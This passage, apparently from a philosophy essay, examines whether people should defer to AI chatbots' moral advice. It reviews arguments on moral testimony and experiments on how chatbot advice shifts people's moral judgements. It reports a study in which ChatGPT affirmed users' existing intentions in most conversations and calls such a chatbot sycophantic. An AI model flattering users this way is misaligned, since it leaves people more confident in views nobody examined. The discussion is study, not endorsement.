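Suppose the daughter knows that the machine's moral answers are right. Hills thinks she would still lack something important if she simply accepted them, because she would know *that* an act is wrong without understanding *why*.

Hills spells out moral understanding as a set of abilities. Take the claim that it would be wrong for the daughter to get her father into the car by telling him they are going out to lunch. Suppose the reason is that he can still grasp what is happening to him, and the lie would deny him any say in it. If she understands why the lunch story is wrong, she accepts both the claim and the reason, and in suitable circumstances she can:

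- follow the explanation when somebody else gives it;
- explain it in her own words;
- work out from the reason that the lunch story is wrong;
- reach the right conclusion in a similar case, such as whether to sell his house without telling him;
- give the right reason if she hears only that the lunch story is wrong;
- give the right reason if she hears only that selling the house in secret is wrong.

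She also has to be right, because nobody can understand why something is true if it is false. Hills compares these abilities to knowing how to swim or ride a bicycle. Both are hard to learn from a description, and most people need practice.

Understanding helps people judge the next case correctly. Hills also connects it with *morally worthy* action, which is doing the right thing for the right reasons. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change only out of self-interest. He acts rightly but deserves no moral credit. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right. He means well, but the reasons that make honesty right play no part in his choice. On this view, if the daughter drops the lunch story just because the machine labelled it wrong, she does the right thing but her action lacks moral worth.

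Howell doubts this last step. He imagines two people who both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, and Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Sally got her belief from the priest, but he is not her reason for acting on it. Hills could answer that Sally still can't say what is wrong with lying, so she isn't responding to whatever makes it wrong. That is true, but many decent people would also struggle to explain why lying is wrong.

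Two of Howell's other characters suggest that understanding isn't quite what people who defer are missing. Ursula reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it, but she can't explain herself and leaves the theory to others. Urkel can explain any moral conclusion in detail but has no moral intuitions, so he has to ask an app whether causing needless pain is bad. Urkel has most of the abilities on Hills's list and Ursula lacks several, yet she seems the better person. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account can't explain why first-hand experience contributes so much to it.

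Hills's biggest difficulty is showing that anyone gains by refusing a reliable answer. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that moral understanding is valuable and that another person's word gives at best knowledge, but denies that people would understand more if they disregarded what a reliable adviser told them. The daughter can accept a correct answer and still work out why it is correct, but if she ignores it, she may end up with neither knowledge nor understanding.

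Hills partly concedes this. A temperate person would stop after one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop after one shouldn't try to copy her. Similarly, some people should exercise their own moral judgement to improve it, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Hills concludes that trusting moral testimony is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable.

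Hills's argument is also aimed mainly at *pure moral testimony*, meaning moral claims made without reasons, but chatbots usually give plenty of reasons. Sliwa notes that telling someone an act is wrong *because* it is cruel can pass on some of the explanation too. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential. In a 2019 paper, Hills herself distinguished *transmission*, which gives a learner second-hand knowledge, from *propagation*, which gives first-hand knowledge.

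Given the same chatbot answer, the daughter may skip to the recommendation, or she may go through the reasons and decide whether they are good. If she assesses them, it hardly matters whether they actually produced the machine's verdict, because a good reason is worth having wherever it came from. But if she takes the reasons on trust, she could repeat them to her brother almost word for word and still have no idea whether they apply to the sale of the house.

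### Borrowed beliefs and character

Howell's own explanation is about character. A generous person gives reliably, wants to give, feels good about it and has sensible beliefs about when to do it, and each of these supports the others. A moral belief taken on trust usually comes without the desires, feelings and habits that would support it. Howell compares this to accepting an expert's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera but having no desire to hear it. That is harmless, if a little odd. It is more serious if someone accepts on trust that strangers' needs matter as much as his family's and gives money accordingly, but feels only the loss of the money.

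A person who has to ask whether suffering is bad probably already lacks some ordinary human feelings, as well as a fact. After deferring, people who don't know what supports their new belief may not notice when it conflicts with their other beliefs. Howell expects them to praise and blame others erratically, which makes them hard to trust.

Howell's clearest example is Gary, who distrusts his own moral intuitions and so looks up every moral question in a reliable app and does what it recommends. Howell gives Gary credit for wanting to get things right. But if Gary visits a sick aunt because the app recommended it, Howell faults him for not acting out of kindness, though he finds no fault with the visit.

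Hills replies that beliefs people form for themselves can be just as isolated. Someone may "just see" that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting this to anything else he thinks. A belief taken on trust may instead fit well with everything a person already believes and feels, and accepting it may be a first step towards a better character. Howell can allow for this, because on his definition the daughter stops deferring once her own feelings and values sustain the belief. But his criticism then applies only to people who never get past the first step.

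In *Moral testimony pessimism*, Crisp (2014) makes the similarly limited claim that relying on other people's moral testimony is bad *pro tanto*. This means that something always counts against it, though other considerations may count for more, just as a drug's side effects are bad even when the drug is the right one to take. Crisp was responding to *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, in which Lillehammer (2014) doubted that such reliance is always objectionable and argued that it raises no distinctive puzzle. According to Crisp, a person who defers may lack practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do, and perhaps full autonomy too.

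Howell rejects the point about autonomy because people can freely choose to defer and then freely choose whether to act on what they have learned. The disagreement is partly about what autonomy covers. The daughter may freely consult the machine and freely sign the forms, but the judgement in between is the machine's.

Examples of justified deference can't refute Crisp, because he agrees that it is sometimes justified. But the daughter can't use his view to decide what to do unless she knows how much the *pro tanto* badness weighs, and for a single question it may weigh very little. Covaci (2019), in a doctoral thesis, suggests shifting the debate from single cases to recurrent moral deference. The objection about character is certainly more plausible there, since twenty years of borrowed answers might change a person in a way that one answer hardly would.

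This matters especially for machines, because a chatbot will answer every question at any hour, whereas friends would soon tire of being consulted as often as Gary consults his app. Gary is Howell's hypothetical example, but anyone with a phone can now try to rely on a machine as he does.

### When someone else pays for the mistake

Sliwa thinks strange examples have misled philosophers, and starts from ordinary ones. An engaged couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. A journalist about to visit a conflict zone asks a friend whether dodging her family's questions would be lying. The couple and the journalist could know all the relevant facts and still be unsure what is right. They take their friends' word for it, which seems sensible.

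She gives two reasons why it can be sensible. The first is bias, since the couple would save money if the answer were yes. The second is skill, since learning to spot unfairness may be like learning to read X-rays, where a person who has seen more cases notices more. Hills describes a similar example by the philosopher Karen Jones, in which Peter is firmly against sexism but bad at recognising it, except in blatant cases. Jones thinks that when the women he knows tell him a certain man is sexist, he should believe them even if he can't see why.

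Hills would say that people who take advice properly still assess it for themselves. Sliwa answers that this may be a mistake if their own judgement is the problem. For example, if a couple's finances are biasing their judgement, they will still be biased when they reconsider their friend's advice, and may well talk themselves out of it.

Sliwa then explains the strange examples without blaming deference. In one, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving her is worth ruining his new suit. It is appalling that he needs to ask, but since he does, phoning is the best thing he can do. Eleanor's mistake was to rely on one friend about a controversial question. In other cases, people ask for advice so that they can blame the adviser later.

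Gary's case is harder to explain away, because he doesn't want to blame anybody, his app is reliable and many of his questions are uncontroversial. Sliwa might compare him with one of her characters, Maria, who has so little confidence that she leaves every moral decision to her husband. Sliwa agrees that something has gone badly wrong in Maria's case, but she attributes this to Maria's lack of self-worth and thinks it would be as troubling if Maria deferred about food and clothes. If that also explains Gary's case, Sliwa and Howell agree that he is badly off but disagree about why.

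Enoch (2014), in *A Defense of Moral Deference*, goes further and argues that deference can be a duty. Other things being equal, people ought to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. If an adviser is more likely than you to be right, following the adviser lowers that risk, so deferring may be required, and even admirable.

Another of Sliwa's examples shows how refusing to take moral advice can affect other people. Susan's friends have been playing pranks on a new girl in her class. They say they are only teasing, but Susan suspects they are bullying the girl. She knows she is likely to make excuses for her friends, but she can ask someone who has no stake in the matter.

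In an invented example, 100 pupils are in Susan's position. In 50 cases the new girl is being bullied, and in the other 50 she is being harmlessly teased. On their own, the pupils miss 60% of the bullying and mistake 10% of the teasing for bullying. The adviser misjudges 20% of each.

| | Bullied girls who get no help | Groups of friends wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils decide for themselves | 30 | 5 |
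| Pupils follow the adviser | 10 | 10 |

If the pupils defer, 20 more bullied girls get help and five more groups of friends face a false accusation. Deferring is therefore better unless a false accusation is more than four times as bad as leaving a girl to the bullies. Susan might refuse to defer because she wants to understand the matter for herself. That would be admirable if she alone could be harmed, but her mistakes would mostly harm the new girl, who never agreed to take that risk for the sake of Susan's moral education.

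This is a strong argument against a general ban on moral deference, but a weaker one for deferring to machines, because the example assumes that the adviser judges better than Susan and that she knows it. No chatbot has an established error rate for questions like hers. Other things may not be equal either. If Susan asks every time, she may become worse at recognising bullying when she cannot ask, and the girls she later fails to help matter as much as this one.

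Enoch accepts that there is something fishy about moral deference even when it is justified. In *Moral Deference*, a summary of his argument, he connects the unease with the emotions that usually accompany moral judgements. These emotions are directed at particular good and bad things, such as this girl's misery, and not at rightness in general. If Susan steps in only because the adviser said it was right, she may feel no sympathy for the girl. He also thinks the unease extends to any *opaque* evidence in morality. A bare verdict from a machine would be a good example, since it indicates that an act is wrong without revealing what is wrong with it.

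### Can a machine have moral authority?

Hills, Howell and Enoch allow that a reliable adviser can be a source of moral knowledge. But in *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that moral advisers cannot be ranked by reliability.

Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. With aggressive treatment he will probably live another decade in reduced health. Without it he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam loves his father and doesn't know what to do. He installs an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts with great accuracy. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

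Sparrow compares Adam with a man who uses an app to work out his mortgage and a man who follows a good garage's advice about his car. Both behave sensibly, and if the advice turns out to be wrong, they can console themselves that they made a reasonable choice. Adam's behaviour seems shallow, and he can't console himself that way. If he comes to regret the decision, he will feel remorse for what *he* did to his father.

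Sparrow's explanation has two parts. The first is that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person in a way that a sum does not. Anyone could work out the mortgage instead of the borrower, but nobody else can take over Adam's decision as his father's son. The second part concerns advice:

1. The weight of moral advice depends partly on the life and character of the person who gives it.
2. People recognise wisdom and seriousness in an adviser through what they know of that person's life, and through face, voice and manner.
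3. A machine has no life of the relevant kind, and no face or body expressive enough to show whether it means what it says.
4. So a machine has no moral authority, and is neither wise nor foolish. At most it can advise people as a book does.

Sparrow observes that the same sentence can be profound when a moral exemplar says it and banal when it is printed on a tea towel. He also thinks a machine can't make ethical decisions of its own, because it makes no sense to imagine a machine suffering remorse for what it has done.

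Anonymous advice is a good test of the first premise. Suppose the daughter reads two unsigned posts on a forum for carers. One suggests that she find out what her father feared when he made her promise, because being abandoned may have frightened him more than the building did. The other reads, "I broke the same promise to my mother, and I have never regretted it." She later learns that a chatbot wrote both.

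The first post is as useful as before, because the daughter can still ask her father the question, and the reason for asking it never depended on who suggested it. The second is now worthless, because it offered her an experience that nobody had. Sparrow's premise therefore holds for only some advice. He partly agrees, since he says that anyone can usefully explain a moral theory or a new way to frame a dilemma, but he thinks the most valuable advice comes from people who have faced a similar dilemma. It often does, though a stranger's good question may help her more than a cousin's account of what he did.

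Moral books cause more trouble for Sparrow. Readers have found guidance in the Book of Job for more than two thousand years, and nobody knows who wrote it. Since they can't consult the author's life or watch the author's face, readers who find the book wise must be judging it by the words. Sparrow could reply that somebody who had suffered wrote it, and that this matters even if readers know nothing else about the person. But then readers can't detect what gives the book its authority, and a machine's text might affect them in the same way. He can still say that they would be mistaken in the machine's case, but not that people need a face and a biography to tell deep advice from shallow.

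Unlike a book, a chatbot can ask the daughter about her father and respond to her answer, which makes it more useful to her than most books. It can also produce the sentence about the broken promise without an author, which a book cannot.

Sparrow's argument is least convincing where other people are at risk. Whether the new girl is being bullied does not depend on the adviser's life experience. If a machine recognised bullying more often than Susan, she would have a reason to listen to it even though it has never attended school. Adam remains answerable for his decision, but neither that nor his remorse shows that he would have decided better without the app.

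Landes and colleagues think deference to language models is particularly inappropriate for a related reason. The models generate text from statistical patterns in language, without any commitment to truth. Pocket calculators have no commitment to truth either, and people rightly rely on them, but people know how accurate calculators are and don't know this about language models. Landes and colleagues add that this lack of commitment stops mattering if users change their minds only because they have judged the reasons for themselves.

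### How much weight to give the answer

Refusing all moral deference would be too strict. Peter would then go on missing sexism and Sam might let the child drown, and even the main critics of deference don't recommend refusing it entirely. It is more useful to treat a machine's answer as one piece of evidence, or to accept it for now and work out the reasons later.

Landes and colleagues call the first option *partial* deference, in which someone's word is one reason for a belief alongside others. Sliwa thinks sensible people treat even reliable advisers this way. If a trusted doctor recommended a spoonful of cyanide for a headache, his patient should weigh the advice against what she knows about cyanide.

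A simple calculation shows how this might work for the daughter. Suppose that there is a right answer, and that before she consults the machine she thinks there is a 40% chance that moving her father is right. The machine recommends the move. If *p* is her starting probability and *r* is the chance that the machine gives the right answer, whichever answer that is, her new probability should be:

P = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

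If the machine is right 80% of the time, her probability should rise from 40% to about 73%, so even partial deference would change her mind. If it is right 55% of the time, her probability should rise only to about 45%, and she should still lean towards keeping him at home. The calculation assumes that the machine's answer doesn't depend on what she already thinks. If she described the situation in a way that would have drawn the same recommendation whatever the truth, the answer is no evidence and she should stay at 40%. If the machine's reasons have already persuaded her, its verdict should add little, because she would be counting the same reasons twice.

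Since nobody knows the value of *r* for a question like hers, she has good grounds to give the bare verdict little weight and concentrate on the reasons. Her brother's opinion deserves more weight. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that people who deliberate well together must sometimes defer to one another, within limits, and that too much trust in oneself can derail the discussion. Her brother will also have to live with the decision, and he may notice things about their father that she is too tired to see.

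The second option, deference as a stopgap, makes most sense when a decision is urgent, a mistake would hurt someone else, and the person deciding has good reason to think the adviser's judgement is better than her own. A carer who knows she is exhausted and angry may have good reason to think this even of a fairly ordinary adviser. Stopgap deference makes least sense for a question like whether to eat meat, where thoughtful people disagree and there is usually time to think.

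If the daughter accepts the machine's answer on Friday because the home needs a reply, she can spend the weekend working out whether she agrees with it and whether the same reasons would allow her to sell the house. If she never does, and asks the machine about the house too, she is starting to live like Gary.

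## Whether people defer to moral advice from machines

According to premise D1 of the dependence objection, real people will come to resemble Gary, the fictional user of a moral app, by taking a machine's moral answers instead of working out their own. Psychologists have tested part of this prediction by showing people a dilemma with some advice and measuring how far their judgements move towards that advice.

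People who change their minds after reading a machine's moral advice haven't necessarily deferred to it. If the daughter changes hers, she may have simply trusted the machine, or she may have found its reasons convincing.

### How to tell deference from persuasion

An experimenter can't see which of these happened, but can change one feature of the advice, keep everything else the same, and check whether people's judgements shift further.

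| What changes | If people defer | If the reasons persuade them |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser's name | A more trusted name moves them further | The name makes no difference |
| The adviser's record | A bad record weakens the advice | The record makes no difference |
| The reasons | A bare recommendation works as well as a reasoned one | Good reasons move them further |

Changing the adviser's name or track record only detects people who defer to advisers they trust. Neither change would affect someone who defers to any adviser, or someone who weighs the reasons. Changing the reasons distinguishes these two people better. Even then, someone who follows a recommendation given without reasons may not be deferring, because it may have prompted her to look at the case again and think of the reasons herself.

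### Two opposite answers from ChatGPT

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) report the first well-known experiment in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

The researchers kept three answers on each side and recruited 1,851 Americans. Each participant read one answer, then judged one of two ways to save five people: diverting a runaway trolley towards one person (the "switch" version) or pushing a man off a bridge to stop it (the "bridge" version). Half were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, and half that it came from a moral adviser.

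In the bridge version, 63% of participants thought pushing the man was right when ChatGPT advised it, compared with 25% when ChatGPT advised against it. When the advice was labelled as coming from a moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. The advice also influenced judgements in the switch version, and the label made no significant difference in either version.

Afterwards, 80% of the participants said that they would have made the same judgement without the advice. That figure alone doesn't show that any of them were wrong, even though the two ChatGPT groups in the bridge version ended up 38 points apart. If *x*% of people would have approved of pushing without any advice, then one group moved by 63 − *x* points and the other by *x* − 25. These add up to 38 whatever *x* is, so on average only 19% of each group need have changed their answer. The other 81% could truthfully have said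 the advice made no difference.

The better evidence comes from which participants admitted to being influenced. Krügel and colleagues used people's own reports to work out what each would have said without advice. If people knew when the advice had moved them, these reconstructed answers should have agreed between the groups given opposite advice. Instead, the groups remained about as far apart as before, except in the bridge version with the human adviser, where the gap shrank. People may have known roughly how often advice changes minds, but not whether it had changed their own. They were also more confident about themselves than about others, and only 67% thought that the other participants would have judged the same without advice.

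The size of these effects is uncertain because the analysis covers only the 767 people who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. People who skipped the advice could hardly follow it, so excluding them probably makes the advice look more influential than it would be among people in general.

There was also no group without advice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) included one in a study in Japan and describes no such filter. Advice from GPT-4 moved judgements about the switch dilemma but had no significant effect on judgements about the bridge dilemma, whether it was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or an expert. Ikeda suggests that decisions based on strong negative emotions are harder to influence. That explanation doesn't fit the American results, where advice had its largest effect on the bridge dilemma.

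### Advice without reasons

ChatGPT had given arguments for its answers, and these might have persuaded people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this in a preregistered experiment, with the method and analysis fixed in advance. They took one of the old answers on each side and made a copy of each with every sentence deleted except the recommendation. The results cover 1,269 people, who all judged the bridge version.

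| Adviser | Reasons? | Approved of pushing when advised to | Approved when advised not to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

People found advice more plausible when it came with reasons, but they followed it no more often, whichever source it came from. If anything, the gaps were slightly larger without reasons.

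Krügel and colleagues concluded that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. Choosing between two bad options is unpleasant, so people accept whatever advice they get and justify it to themselves afterwards. As evidence, they cite ratings by people who followed the advice. Those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave the adviser less moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral adviser, but rated the same advice as more plausible. On this reading, people who can't justify following the advice by the adviser's authority justify it by the strength of the argument instead.

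A simpler explanation for those ratings is that people who give a chatbot no authority follow its advice only if it seems plausible, whereas people who respect their adviser may follow advice that seems weaker. People who followed ChatGPT's advice would then rate it as more plausible even if nobody was rationalising.

The idea of an easy escape also fits the bridge version poorly. Only 22.5% of the people who got no advice from Ikeda thought it right to push the man. Most people don't seem torn about this case, and anyone who wanted an easy way out could have refused to push. Yet about three quarters of those advised to push in the American experiment approved of it. Some may have gone along with what the experimenters seemed to want, since they earned $1.25 for about five minutes and nobody's life depended on the answer. The 2026 journal version, *Justification optional*, is more cautious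 and says only that advice "might offer" an easy escape.

### Selling a laptop to an uncle

Landes and colleagues used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others, because few people ever have to decide whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked their view on a 100-point scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option). All three studies took place in the UK.

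In the first study, 189 people judged six dilemmas after reading four sentences of advice on each. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". People who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the chatbot (58 against 51 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic, but his name did not make the advice significantly more persuasive.

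The second study first gave 490 people some experience with the adviser. They judged a dilemma, then asked "AdviceAI" their own questions. AdviceAI was GPT-4o, instructed to be either very useful or useless. When someone asked the useless version about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the useless version at −33 on average and the useful version at 38.

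Everyone then returned to the first dilemma and read sensible advice from the first study, now under AdviceAI's name. The people who got selfish advice and those who got altruistic advice moved apart by 24 points with the useful version and 29 with the useless version. This difference could be due to chance, but its 95% range implies that a bad record weakened the advice's effect by at most about 5 points. One sensible answer also repaired much of the damage to AdviceAI's reputation, raising its average quality rating from −33 to about 1.

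Neither result shows that the reasons given for the advice influenced participants, so the third study varied those reasons. All 663 participants chatted with the useful AdviceAI and then read advice to take the selfish option. One group got the original reasons. A second got the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to make it as long as the others. The third got absurd reasons, including that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

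The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. Good reasons moved them about 10 points, a figure inferred from the average for the two groups, but the difference was not significant. After absurd reasons, such as AdviceAI's claim that squirrels had foretold the sale, answers moved about 7 points towards the altruistic option. Bad reasons may backfire, but the researchers had not predicted this result. The study also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some people may have drifted towards the altruistic option on their own.

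Landes and colleagues think that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and follow it if nothing looks wrong. Someone might skim a computer-written email the same way before sending it. This would be deference, but not blind deference. Participants mostly rejected the idea that the recommendation was a reason to change their answer.

Two features of the third study weaken this conclusion. The first is that its null result is imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the extra effect of good reasons could be anywhere from −1 to 7 points, and 7 points would double the effect of a bare recommendation. The larger trolley experiment makes a benefit that large less likely, but it used a very different dilemma.

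The other is that the version without reasons still contained one. The neutral summary reminded readers that the uncle would pay $200 and a stranger $300, and the extra $100 is the main reason to break the promise. Someone who read "sell it for more" and was persuaded by the two prices was responding to that reason. It would be better to use a dilemma whose most important reason is easy to overlook, so that anyone who follows a bare recommendation has to take it on trust.

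A more direct test would be to discredit the advice afterwards. Once people have changed their answers, the experimenter could tell half of them that a coin toss had decided what the adviser recommended, then ask everyone again. People in that half who had deferred to the adviser should go back to their first answer.

### When two advisers disagree

Wolff (2026) reports four further studies in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Regensburg. Advice from AI again influenced people about as much as advice from humans, in both sacrificial and everyday dilemmas. People also changed decisions they had already made when the advice contradicted those decisions.

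In one of these studies, participants read advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When both recommended the same option, most people chose it. When the advisers disagreed, people chose based on the content of the advice and how helpful they found it, not on which adviser was human. Wolff interprets advice as a shortcut that saves people effort. That fits the cases where the advisers agreed, but opposite recommendations offer no shortcut, and at least some people then seem to have read the arguments. Showing the daughter two chatbots' answers instead of one might therefore help her think for herself.

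In the sacrificial dilemmas, advice to respect a duty reliably changed people's decisions, but advice to maximise the number of lives saved had little effect. In the earlier trolley experiments in America, people had followed either kind of advice.

### Where reasons did matter

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, June 2026) reached a different conclusion about reasons. The experiment adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's method for studying how people give in to a group that unanimously gives a wrong answer. At a laboratory in Moscow, 165 people judged 18 moral dilemmas. Some answered alone, some joined a video call in which the other participants were actors, and some listened to what they believed was an autonomous AI. The AI was a set of recordings in a robotic voice that a hidden assistant played.

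On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the group or the machine chose an option that goes against common moral views. Some participants received only the machine's answer, while others also received a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm or to the principle of double effect, which distinguishes intending a harm from merely foreseeing it.

The machine that gave reasons influenced people more than the one that didn't, by 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large difference. The machine that gave reasons had about as much influence as the human group, but the human group's influence was more superficial. With the human group, 56% of the answers people spoke aloud on the call differed from those they wrote on a private form, compared with under 3% with the machine that gave reasons.

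| | Krügel and colleagues, second experiment | Landes and colleagues, third study | Venerina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,269 | 663 | 165, in four groups |
| Dilemmas with the tested advice | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Form of the advice | A transcript | A written passage, after a chat | A robotic voice |
| Side it took | For or against pushing | Selfish | Against common moral views, 12 times |
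| Did reasons add anything? | No | No clear difference | Yes, a lot |

The number of dilemmas may explain the conflict. A single unexplained recommendation to sell a laptop for more money looks reasonable enough, but a machine that repeatedly chooses what most people consider wrong, without giving reasons, soon looks broken. Participants described it that way in interviews. One called it "a soulless machine", and several thought its developers had not finished training it. A justification would remove that suspicion. If this explanation is right, the Moscow results are compatible with the idea that people accept advice that seems good enough, because whether advice seems good enough depends on what the adviser has just said.

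The content of the machine's reasons may not have persuaded anyone. One participant who heard them said of the machine that "the fundamental postulates are built into him", which sounds more like respect for an expert than agreement with an argument. To test this, the researchers would need a machine that cites learned-sounding principles irrelevant to the case. If it persuaded people equally well, the original reasons worked by making the machine seem expert.

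Venerina and colleagues suggest that people genuinely changed their minds, since their written answers matched what they had said aloud. But people have little reason to save face in front of a recording, so the match mostly shows that they felt no social pressure, and they could still have deferred sincerely. The experiment had about 40 people in each group, so it needs repeating before it can outweigh the two larger ones.

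### Distrust in the abstract

Most people say they do not want moral advice from a machine. Most participants in the study by Meincke and colleagues declined it when they had seen only the dilemmas. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett found a similar aversion across four preregistered studies with 2,604 people, and it was stronger when the advice was utilitarian. Even participants who agreed with the machine expected to disagree with it in future, according to the University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions*.

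This distrust doesn't protect people very well from being influenced by artificial advice. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones, but still tended to adjust their judgements towards the artificial advice. Similarly, people had a higher opinion of the philosopher with the invented name, but this didn't make his advice more influential.

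People's own accounts of how they treat advice therefore deserve some suspicion. *Robots in the moral loop* describes a field study of ethical decisions in the military, in which participants questioned the machine adviser's moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following the adviser blindly. Their reports may have been accurate, but most of the people who read ChatGPT's trolley advice would also have denied following it blindly.

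Some people who seem to defer to a machine may just agree with it. Liu and Moore found in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* that people were more willing to act on an AI's verdict when it matched what they already believed or when they felt positive about AI in general.

People's willingness to defer to a machine also depends on its job. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people preferred AI to humans for upholding moral rules that others had already set, because they thought AI had no ulterior motives. In a study of 121 people reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), participants refused every available AI adviser in 12% of choices when deciding whom to consult, and in 38% when deciding who would act on their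 behalf.

Park and colleagues also let people choose among advisers after seeing samples of their advice. In 40% of choices, participants picked an adviser that appealed to the values they ranked higher but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. They picked an adviser that reached the expected verdict for the wrong reasons in only about 30%. People who merely wanted an answer should not care so much how the adviser reached it. But participants were choosing whom to ask, and people may look for good reasons when they choose an adviser and then skim its advice.

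### A live conversation about real money

Most of this advice came from older models, and researchers had chosen in advance which side it would take. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, let people talk to ChatGPT-5.5 about a decision with real consequences. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

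People rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, although they tend to say the opposite when asked in general terms. But average donations did not differ significantly between those who talked to ChatGPT (£25.80), those who talked to a person (£28.30) and those who got no advice (£30.40).

This is weaker evidence against deference than it looks, because ChatGPT adapted its advice to what people already meant to do, which often left them nothing to defer to. It affirmed their intentions in 87% of conversations, against 47% for the human advisers, and neither kind of adviser openly challenged people more than a few per cent of the time. When the researchers put the decision to ChatGPT directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, its suggestions averaged about £37, nearly the same as the human advisers'.

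An experiment with fixed advice can therefore overstate how often a chatbot changes people's minds in ordinary use. If the daughter makes clear that she wants her father to stay at home, a sycophantic chatbot may tell her to keep him there. She would follow this advice because she already wanted to, not out of deference, and she would feel more confident in her view even though nobody had examined it.

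### What a few minutes can't show

D1 is about what people do when they are free to choose whether to consult a machine. In the experiments with prewritten advice, participants received it without asking for it. People who distrust machines may never ask, as Landes and colleagues point out. The experiments measured how advice influences people who have read it, not how often people seek it. If people consulted a machine about only one moral question in fifty, and its advice changed one in five of those judgements, it would change one judgement in 250 overall.

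The experiments also can't show whether people stop working things out for themselves. Participants had to give an answer, and in several studies they had to form a view before seeing the advice, a step that a habitual user might skip. The dilemmas belonged to strangers, and mistakes had no consequences for the participants. The daughter, deciding about her own father's future, might read the advice far more carefully than someone finishing a paid survey, or less carefully if she is exhausted and has to answer by Friday.

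Regular use could make her defer less or more. After a few months, she might notice that the chatbot's verdict changes with her wording, and trust it less. Or its answers might seem good enough so often that she no longer checks them. A longer experiment could tell which happens. Volunteers would use a chatbot as they pleased for several months and report real moral decisions as they came up. On randomly chosen days, the researchers would ask volunteers for their own view and reasons before the chatbot replied. If D1 is true, a growing share of them should have no view or reasons to offer.

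## Whether relying on machines weakens human judgement

Someone who no longer forms a view before the chatbot answers may still be able to form one. The experiments on advice don't show whether people lose this ability, because they measured what people chose after reading advice, not how well they would judge without it a year later. Premise D2 of the dependence objection is that people keep up their moral judgement by using it, and D3 is the prediction that people who rely on machines will therefore lose some of theirs. How likely that is depends on how people come to judge well.

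### The argument from practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor gave the best-known account of moral deskilling. Sociologists already used the word "deskilling" for what happened to machinists when factories bought automated machine tools. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, applied the idea to soldiers, and in 2015 she extended it to social media and care robots. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

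1. Acting well takes skill as well as good intentions. An honest person has learned whom to tell the truth, when, and how much of it.
2. People acquire this skill, which Aristotle called practical wisdom, by repeated practice, at first with guidance from someone who already has it. Textbooks are not enough.
3. When machines take over a kind of moral decision, people have fewer occasions to practise it.
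4. So fewer people acquire the skill, and people who already have it may lose it.

One of her examples is an officer who supervises an automated defence against cyberattacks. The system detects an intruder, works out a counter-attack and asks the officer to approve it. To overrule it sensibly, the officer would have to know what a proportionate response looks like. People learn that by making such decisions, getting some wrong and being corrected by more experienced colleagues, but in this officer's unit the machine has made those decisions for years. The officer may also have only a fraction of a second to object.

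Vallor thinks something would be lost even if the machine decided well. She compares this to a world where nobody could make beautiful things by hand any more, which would be sad even if factories made equally good ones.

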